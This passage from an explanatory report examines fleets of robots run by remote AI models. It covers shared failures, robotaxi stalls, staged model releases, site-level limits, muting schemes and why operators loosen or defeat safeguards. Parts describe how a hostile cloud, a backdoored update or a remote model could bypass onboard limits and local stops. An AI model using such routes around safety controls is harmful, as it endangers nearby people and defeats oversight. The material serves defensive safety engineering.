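Buildings already protect against part of this. A lift with an overload sensor won't move when overloaded, and a circuit breaker will cut power to the chargers if they draw too much current, whatever the remote model commands. A storage platform usually has no such device. Cutting power to the chargers can also leave robots with flat batteries, unable to carry out an exit that requires movement. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes driverless cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco.

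Many robots stopping at once can be dangerous when people depend on their work. If one delivery robot in a hospital stops, a staff member can carry the medicine instead, but the hospital may not have enough staff to replace all 20 robots at once.

When many robots stop at once, they also have to wait for help. Suppose ten remote assistants each need two minutes to restart a robot. Together they can restart 300 robots an hour, which is enough on an ordinary day. But if all 1,000 robots in a fleet stop at the same time, restarting them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Doing it within ten minutes would take 200 assistants.

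Small product faults multiply in the same way. If each of the fleet's 1,000 robots assembles 100 products a day and a new model tightens one screw slightly too little, the fleet makes 100,000 faulty products a day. If the screw takes 30 working days to come loose, the fleet will have made 3 million faulty products before the first customer complains. Human workers at 50 sites would be unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day.

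Learning from a fleet's own work could spread such a fault. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robot arms that share one model in the cloud. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, the model learns to imitate the successes, and the updated version returns to the fleet. If people overlook a loose screw and label the attempt a success, the training could pass the fault on to every robot. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, but a hidden fault would not lower that score.

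### Fleet incidents so far

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado uses robots that drive on a grid. According to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021), about 100 firefighters needed more than 13 hours to bring it under control. Around 800 staff had left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody reported any injuries.

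The cause of the fire is less certain than many headlines suggested. Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, cites the company for the explanation that three robots had crashed into each other. Logistics Manager quotes Ocado as saying that the fire "appears to have been caused by" the collision. Eleven days after the fire, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) still reported two robots, and said that the fire brigade considered the cause unclear. A damaged battery could explain how a collision started a fire, but that is an inference.

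There is also no evidence that a bad model or a shared fault was involved. The incident is relevant because a collision between a few robots may have stopped a whole site. Retail Insight Network quotes Ocado as saying the damage affected less than 1% of the grid, yet the company cancelled thousands of orders. The warehouse handled up to 150,000 orders a week, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*.

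Driverless taxis provide better evidence about many machines reacting to one cause. Onboard software drives them, rather than a remote model, but they depend on a central service for help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. It had introduced the confirmation rule when its fleet was much smaller.

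According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026), the 829 Waymo cars in the area stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of cases the car continued without manual retrieval, which leaves up to 64 that needed it. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

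Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the area, so the county's transport authority, SFCTA, probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The city's agency says the cars' effect on congestion is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points to pictures of Waymo cars blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith correctly suspected that there were more requests than the assistants could handle. Smith also suspected that poor handling of the queue could make delays much longer than the shortage of assistants alone would.

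A similar event happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. Reuters (2026) reported that at least 100 cars were affected and that the police blamed a "system failure". Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026).

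Press accounts say the cars lost their connection to the cloud and each carried out its emergency stop. 凤凰网's Chinese-language commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states this as fact and adds that several drivers ran into the back of stationary cars. This explanation isn't an official finding, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested more cautiously that the stop mechanism might not have allowed for failures on this scale.

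If the press account is right, every car in Wuhan did what its designers intended, but together the cars still created a danger. The Chinese commentary reports that a draft national standard would require such vehicles to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with their onboard systems. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan after about four months, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

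### What the onboard layer contains

The table assumes that the safety layer has the right limits unless the row states otherwise, and that the remote model can't change them.

| Failure | Effect of the onboard layer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's drive fails and its arm speeds up | Prevents most harm | Movement before the brakes stop the arm |
| Bad update commands excessive speed on every robot | Prevents most harm | A few robots whose safety function had already failed, and a fleet that stands still |
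| Bad update causes repeated gentle contact | Reduces it | Each contact is weak, but the number of contacts isn't limited |
| Lost connection to the cloud | Reduces it | Each robot stops safely, but all of them stop at once |
| Robots collide with each other | Reduces it | Slower collisions that may still damage a battery |
| Wrong limit stored in every robot | Misses it | Every robot enforces the wrong limit |
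| Intruder loosens the limits through the update service | Misses it, unless a physical lock blocks the change | Possibly the whole fleet |
| Blocked exits, crowding, overloaded floors | Misses it | Everything |
| Same product fault on every robot | Misses it | Everything |
| Wrong substance or dangerous object | Misses nearly all of it | Harm at ordinary speed and force |

The onboard layer works best when a bad command would break a physical limit that each robot can measure for itself. Each robot has its own sensors and brakes, so it makes little difference whether one robot or 1,000 receive the command. Failures that don't break such a limit need safeguards at the level of the site or the model's release.

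### Releasing a model in stages

An operator can give a new model to 10 robots first, then to 100, and then to all 1,000. With the update that causes a contact every ten minutes, the first 10 robots would together make 60 contacts an hour instead of the usual one every 100 hours. The operator would notice quickly, while the other 990 robots were still running the old model.

Rarer faults take longer to find. To show with 95% confidence that a new model causes a serious failure less than once in 1,000 hours, an operator needs about 3,000 hours of operation without such a failure. Ten robots working 16 hours a day reach that total in 19 days, while 100 robots reach it in two. An operator who receives a new model every week therefore has to start with more robots or accept weaker evidence.

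A staged release should include one stage that covers every robot at a single site, because ten robots at ten different sites would never crowd a corridor or overload a charging circuit. Even then, a staged release can't reveal a backdoor that an attacker activates only after the last stage.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* tested each model 120 times per task on two robots that had not supplied any training data. An operator could run such a test as a first stage before every update, although 120 attempts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.5%.

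Robots in that fleet can run different versions of the model at the same time, and every server reply includes the version number. A robot could use this number to refuse commands from a version its site has not approved. That protects against a mistake in the release, but an intruder on the server could put an approved number on every reply.

### Limiting how many robots act together

A site can also limit how many robots carry out a new task at the same time. For example, if the model sends a task that no robot on the site has done before, a local computer could let two of the 20 robots try it. The others would wait until those two have finished without a contact or an emergency stop. Across 50 sites, 100 robots would make the first attempt instead of 1,000.

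This helps only if the computer can recognise a new command. "Drive to shelf 12" is harmless when one robot receives it and may block an aisle when 20 do. The site therefore also needs to count robots in each zone, as a railway signalling system does with trains on a section of track. For a lift that can carry four loaded robots, the procedure could work as follows:

1. A virtual wall in front of the lift keeps every robot out by default.
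2. A robot that needs the lift asks the site controller, a local computer, for a permit.
3. The site controller grants the permit if fewer than four robots hold one, and the robot's safety controller then opens the wall for that robot only.
4. A sensor at the lift door confirms that the robot has left, and the site controller frees its place.

If the connection fails, the wall stays closed and robots already in the lift still count toward the limit. The same method can cap the number of robots on a platform, in a corridor or at the chargers. The permit has to reach the robot's safety controller by a route the remote model can't use, or the model could open the wall itself. The site controller also has to count robots with its own sensors, not rely on positions from the server.

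### Varied configurations

Differences between robots reduce the chance that one mistake affects all of them. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of setting a dangerous limit. If one team configures the whole fleet, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 robots have a dangerous limit. If two teams each configure half the fleet without consulting each other, the chance that at least one half has a dangerous limit rises to about 2%, but the chance that both do falls to 0.01%.

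The average number of wrongly configured robots is ten in both cases, so variety makes the worst outcome rarer without making errors less common. It also doubles the work of testing and maintenance. The benefit disappears if both teams rely on the same faulty risk assessment or the same wrong braking distance from the manufacturer. Safety controllers from two makers would add protection against attacks, because an intruder would normally need a different method for each.

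### A local stop for the whole site

If 20 robots misbehave, one emergency button could stop them all through a local radio link, so nobody would have to run to each robot's own button. Each robot would expect a regular "all clear" signal from the site and stop when the signal no longer arrives, so jamming the link could stop the robots but not keep them moving.

The incidents in San Francisco and Wuhan show why such a stop needs planning. Robots that halt wherever they are may block a fire exit or trap each other. A better design would have two buttons, one for an immediate stop and another that first sends each robot along a short, locally stored route to a parking space. The operator should also restart robots in small groups, as Waymo did when it returned its cars to their depots in waves.

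People on site also need a way to move a stopped robot. San Francisco's firefighters and ambulance crews depended on a company hotline that was overloaded for the same reason the cars had stopped. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. More remote assistants would shorten the queue, but they can't help if the connection is down. A key that releases the brakes would still let two people push the robot aside.

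A site should stop all its robots only when there are signs of a shared cause, such as two contacts close together. In the fleet of 96 robots, a fault interrupted a robot every 22 minutes on average, but the system restarted each robot separately and lost only 1.3% of total robot time. One such restart took 11 minutes. If every fault had stopped all 96 robots for that long, they would have stood still for at least a third of the time. At the same fault rate per robot, the example fleet would have a fault about every two minutes.

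### If the cloud is hostile

An intruder who controls the server can ignore any rule that the server itself enforces. The table shows which protections survive.

| Protection | Does it work against a hostile cloud? |
|---|---|
| Staged release that the server manages | No, because the intruder can send commands to every robot at once |
| Staged release that each site approves | Only for software that runs on the robot and that the robot checks before installing |
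| Limit on robots carrying out a new command | Yes, if a site controller enforces it, though familiar commands can still cause harm |
| Counting robots per zone | Yes, if the site controller uses its own sensors |
| Counting contacts per site | Yes, if the robots' safety controllers report directly to the site |
| Varied configurations | Partly, if the intruder can't change them through a shared update service |
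| Local stop for the whole site | Yes, if the server can neither block the stop nor restart the robots |

Site controllers can also introduce a common-cause failure. If all 50 download their software from the same cloud that hosts the model, an intruder there could raise every zone limit and disable every local stop. Their updates should come through a separate service with its own signing key, and reach one site before the other 49. A simple site controller that only counts robots and contacts should rarely need updates, so a technician could install each one in person.

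## Why do makers and operators loosen the limits?

Every protection described so far reduces output. The operator sees the lost output every day, while the accident that the protection guards against may not happen for years. People therefore look for ways to relax the limits, some of which are sound engineering.

### What the limits cost

In simulations by Parma and colleagues, the usual separation rule cut a robot arm's average speed to 15% of the planned speed, although better software recovered much of the loss.

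Force limits also slow the arm. Suppose the example arm picks up an object, moves it 0.8 m, releases it and returns. Gripping and releasing take 2 seconds in total, and the arm accelerates as quickly as it brakes.

| Speed limit | Reason for the limit | Cycle time | Cycles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | No contact with people expected | 4.1 s | 878 |
| 0.54 m/s | Blow to the chest | 5.2 s | 688 |
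| 0.34 m/s | Blow to the chest, with a margin for a bad command | 6.9 s | 524 |
| 0.13 m/s | Trapped hand | 14.4 s | 250 |

Protecting the chest reduces output by 22%, or by 40% with the margin. Protecting a trapped hand reduces it by 71%, which gives the integrator a strong reason to remove the gap where a hand could be trapped.

False stops mainly take up staff time. If each of the 1,000 example robots stops needlessly once a day and someone needs five minutes to restart it, the fleet loses only 0.5% of its working time. But the restarts take 83 staff hours a day, or about ten full-time jobs.

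### Ways to loosen a limit

The table runs from the most legitimate way to the least.

| Way | Example | What still protects people |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensing | A more precise scanner reduces the allowance for errors by 10 cm, and the safe distance shrinks from 1.09 m to 0.99 m | The same distance rule |
| Revised risk assessment | The integrator removes a table that could trap a hand and raises the speed limit from 0.13 to 0.54 m/s | The limit for a blow to the chest |
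| Muting | A light curtain ignores a pallet while it passes | Sensors that recognise the pallet, and a timer |
| Weaker default | The maker replaces a block with a warning | The operator's judgement |
| Defeated safeguard | A worker tapes a spare key into the switch of a safety door | Nothing |

A revised risk assessment is sound if something in the workplace has changed. If the integrator merely assumes that people walk at 0.8 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s, the calculated distance falls from 1.09 m to 0.81 m even though people still walk as fast as before.

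Muting, the temporary and automatic suspension of a safety function, is a normal part of factory design. A 1.2 m pallet moving at 0.3 m/s takes 4 seconds to pass through a light curtain, and without muting every pallet would stop the line. Muting also needs supervision. In Omron's *NX-series Safety Control Unit Instructions Reference Manual*, errors in the sensor signal order, the timer or the muting lamp override muting. A person walking through usually doesn't trigger the sensors in the same order as a pallet.

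### A fast arm without a fence

Mantis Robotics, an American company, claims that better sensing can remove the conflict between speed and safety. Its *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) describes an arm that carries 5 kg, reaches 0.9 m and moves at up to 10 m/s. Built-in sensors measure the distance to surrounding objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly. SGS's Finnish branch issued the certificate, and the company states that all 47 safety functions reach Performance Level d (PL d).

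The arm still has to obey the separation rule. Suppose it reacts in 0.05 seconds and brakes at 50 m/s², more than ten times as hard as the example arm. Moving at 10 m/s, it would have to stay at least 1.9 m from a walking person, before any allowance for reach and measurement errors. At 1 m/s it would need only 0.17 m, compared with 0.79 m for the example arm. Fast sensors and strong brakes would let it work much closer to people, but it could reach its top speed only when nobody was near.

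The certificate covers only the arm, under Part 1 of ISO 10218, and not a finished installation. Mantis Robotics gives no output figures for a shared workplace, so the certificate is better evidence for the company's safety claim than for its productivity claim.

### Muting by site cameras

On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, which includes the Outside-In Safety Blueprint, an open-source design for safety systems based on site cameras. Its main example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. NVIDIA says the forklift's onboard sensors may mistake the cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops.

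The blueprint's solution is to mute the forklift's onboard safety system while nobody is nearby:

1. AI software tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. It reports events, such as a person crossing a virtual line at the trailer door.
2. A monitor checks the images for problems such as a blocked lens, dim light or a lost connection.
3. Another program combines events from several cameras. It discards events that arrive late and forwards only those above a confidence threshold.
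4. The decision maker mutes the onboard safety system if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people in the trailer is zero, and nobody is in the restricted area outside. Otherwise it switches the system back on.

NVIDIA claims higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage than onboard sensors alone can provide, but gives no figures for either. If a forklift drives an average of 12 m inside the trailer per pallet, raising its speed from 0.3 m/s to 1.5 m/s would save 32 seconds per pallet, or about 14 minutes on a load of 26.

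If the camera images degrade, the decision maker reactivates the onboard safety system until conditions recover. But after a software fault, according to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, it keeps repeating the command to end muting until an outside controller requests a release. The decision maker rejects that request while any fault remains.

This fallback works only if the fault is noticed in time. The guide's example for keeping people away from a humanoid allows ten missed heartbeats, the regular messages that confirm a connection. Heartbeats arrive every two seconds, so detecting a fault this way takes about 20 seconds, in which a person can walk 32 m. A separate check on the age of the latest decision may act sooner. But if the link to the forklift breaks, no command to end muting can reach it. Muting should therefore expire on the forklift after, say, half a second unless the decision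 maker renews it.

A working camera can also miss someone. The example software adds one to its count when a person enters the trailer and subtracts one when a person leaves. If it misses an entry, the count stays at zero and the forklift may drive muted with a person inside. The restricted area outside doesn't help, because its alert clears once the person walks through. If people enter trailers ten times a day at each of 50 docks and the software misses one entry in 1,000, it will miss someone about every two days.

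The confidence threshold prevents false alarms, but it may make such misses more likely because it can also discard an uncertain sighting of a real person. For muting, counting every uncertain sighting as a person would be safer, though it would slow the forklift.

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes the forklift design as a "safety concept" that TÜV Rheinland has inspected. This kind of inspection can find errors in the planned logic, but it doesn't certify the cameras and software at a particular dock. At the launch in June, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the underlying computer and operating system to see whether they were ready for certification. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* also leaves the decision logic to integrators, so each installation may differ from the concept.

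Muting weakens the forklift's model-independence because Halos lets a message from outside switch off the scanner's protection, which would otherwise stop the forklift whatever happens elsewhere on the site. The system can still be independent of a remote model that drives the forklift, but only if the model's server can't send the mute command, change the restricted area or alter the camera images.

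The decision maker also needs its own processor. In NVIDIA's launch article, it runs on an isolated part of the chip reserved for safety, but in the guide's worked examples it runs on the main processor beside the other software. An integrator who copies the examples unchanged would lose that separation.

Halos uses learned perception to loosen limits as well as to tighten them, so a person the cameras miss is in more danger than if there were no cameras. A safer design would keep the onboard scanner active but narrow its field to fit inside the trailer, so that the forklift would still stop for someone directly in its path.

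### From a block to a warning

A maker can also loosen a limit for everyone at once. The Chinese company DJI builds drones that compare their satellite position with a map of restricted areas. Fortune (2015) reported that the drones would not enter these areas by default, but that users with verified accounts could unlock some of the areas.

From 13 January 2025, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings (DJI, 2025). The former no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DJI had already made the same change in the UK and several EU countries in 2024. Pilots received the change by pressing "Update" in their flight app. According to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, the affected areas include airports, power plants and the White House.

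DJI argues that it introduced the blocks voluntarily in 2013, when there were few drone rules. Authorities have since defined official zones, and drones now broadcast an identification signal that makes offenders easier to find. The company also cites the principle that the operator bears final responsibility.

These are reasonable arguments for a pilot who reads the warning and can lose a licence or pay a fine. But identification helps mainly after the drone has entered the zone, while a block prevents the flight. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) notes that pilots can bypass the warning. It also mentions an unauthorised DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft around the time of the update, but doesn't show that the update caused the collision.

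The same change would be much more serious on a robot controlled by a remote model. A warning protects people only if whoever receives it responds, and a faulty model may not. If the example robot's virtual wall only sent the server a message, a bad update could drive all 1,000 arms through it. DJI's update also shows that limits can be loosened this way without an intruder, because the maker controls the update service.

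### The lawsuit against Figure

Makers may also face pressure to drop safety measures before a product reaches customers. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, and that it fired him days after he raised concerns with executives.

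The complaint, as quoted by Futurism, estimates that one Figure robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. It also alleges that the robot lost a safety feature because its principal engineer disliked how the feature looked. According to a summary by the law firm DDG, Gruendel recommended in writing that Figure keep a certified emergency stop and objected to the end of its certification efforts. He also alleges that, in the month it closed the funding round, the company sharply changed a safety plan it had shown to two investors.

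Figure disputes his account. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. According to the complaint, the company told him the reason was a change in business direction. Figure could have had both reasons, and the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation.

The reported force isn't conclusive either. Many industrial robots could fracture a skull, but fences or working safety functions protect people from them. Such strength does make a reliable emergency stop more important. If the allegations are true, the company knew about the danger when it weakened its protections.

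### Defeated safeguards

Operators can bypass a maker's safeguards after delivery. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), a study by DGUV's predecessor HVBG, defined defeating a safeguard as making it ineffective so that the machine can run in a way its designer didn't intend. It found that people had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, gives newer figures from a survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that safeguards had been defeated on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%.

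| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said people defeat it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors with a safety switch | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 14.9% |

These figures are based on respondents' estimates, not on inspections. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer. The results can't show a trend since 2006, because the older study counted safeguards and the newer one counted machines, though more than half of the respondents believed the problem had become less common over ten years.

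Even so, people may disable far more safety functions than hardware faults do. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, about one robot in the example fleet is unprotected at any moment. If staff had permanently defeated a safeguard on 10% of the robots, 100 would lack that protection when a bad update reached the fleet. The rate may be lower for robot speed limits, because the survey covered machinery in general and a password-protected limit is harder to defeat than a door switch. But even a tenth of the surveyed rate would leave about ten robots unprotected, compared with about one from hardware faults.

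The danger is easy to underestimate. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) reports that most people who work at machines with defeated safeguards know about the tampering, but few feel at greater risk. Yet experts attribute just over a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards. Suppose defeating a safeguard raises a site's injury rate from one every ten years to one every three. The site still has a 72% chance of getting through any given year without an injury, so the change usually appears harmless.

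### Do strict limits backfire?

Some safety experts blame the safeguard as much as the worker. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, argues that in most cases people defeat a safeguard because the protective concept doesn't suit the way they use the machine. Workers then experience the safeguard as harassment and have a strong incentive to bypass it.

In DGUV's survey, respondents named troubleshooting (63.3%), setup (52.1%) and repair (51.1%) as the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards. These tasks require someone to watch the machine closely while it moves. People least often defeat protective devices such as light barriers, which they generally find less of a hindrance.

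But management matters too. In companies that tolerated defeating safeguards, people had done so on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Of the respondents from tolerant companies, 36.8% reported an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9% of the others. The same people judged both their managers and the machines, so the survey can't show how much of the difference the managers caused.

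The argument justifies loosening a limit that is stricter than necessary. Suppose staff would bypass the safety function on 100 of the 1,000 robots if the limit were 0.34 m/s, but on only 20 if it were 0.54 m/s. If a better drive prevents the arm from speeding up before it brakes, 0.54 m/s still protects the chest, and the higher limit keeps the safety function working on 80 more robots. A limit of 1.0 m/s might reduce bypassing further, but every arm could then hit someone with excessive force.

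Makers can often remove the reason for bypassing a limit without raising it. A slow mode with a hold-to-run button lets a technician watch a fault safely. An operator can also let the remote model read the limits, but not change them, so that it plans movements that don't trigger stops.

### What holds the limits in place

Certification makes loosening a limit more expensive, because the change requires new tests and sometimes a new assessment. However, a certificate describes the robot as the maker submitted it, so it gives little information about changes that staff make later.

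The maker's own staff can set a bad example. In DGUV's survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards during commissioning or servicing. Some reported that the machine arrived with spare parts for defeating its safety switches.

Liability gives companies a reason to take written warnings seriously, because the warnings can be used as evidence in court, as Gruendel's may be. It restrains a maker less when the maker can pass responsibility to the operator, as DJI did with its pilots. Accident insurers have a more direct interest in preventing injuries, because they pay for them whoever is at fault. But neither liability nor insurance reliably changes what happens on the shop floor, since 50.7% of respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated.

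Customers can demand protection before they buy. About 56% of respondents said their companies consider the defeating of safeguards when buying machines, with a lower share in small firms (34%) than in large ones (65%). Buyers of AI-driven robots have further reasons to be demanding. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model for much of the rating. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and the paper concludes that progress depends partly on building safety into the whole system. Factories may therefore refuse to buy robots from a maker that drops safety work to launch sooner.

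Operators can also check their own data for defeated safeguards. If each robot averages one protective stop a day for a passing person, a period of ten working days with no stops would occur by chance only about once in 22,000. A robot with that record is worth inspecting, because someone may have covered its scanner.
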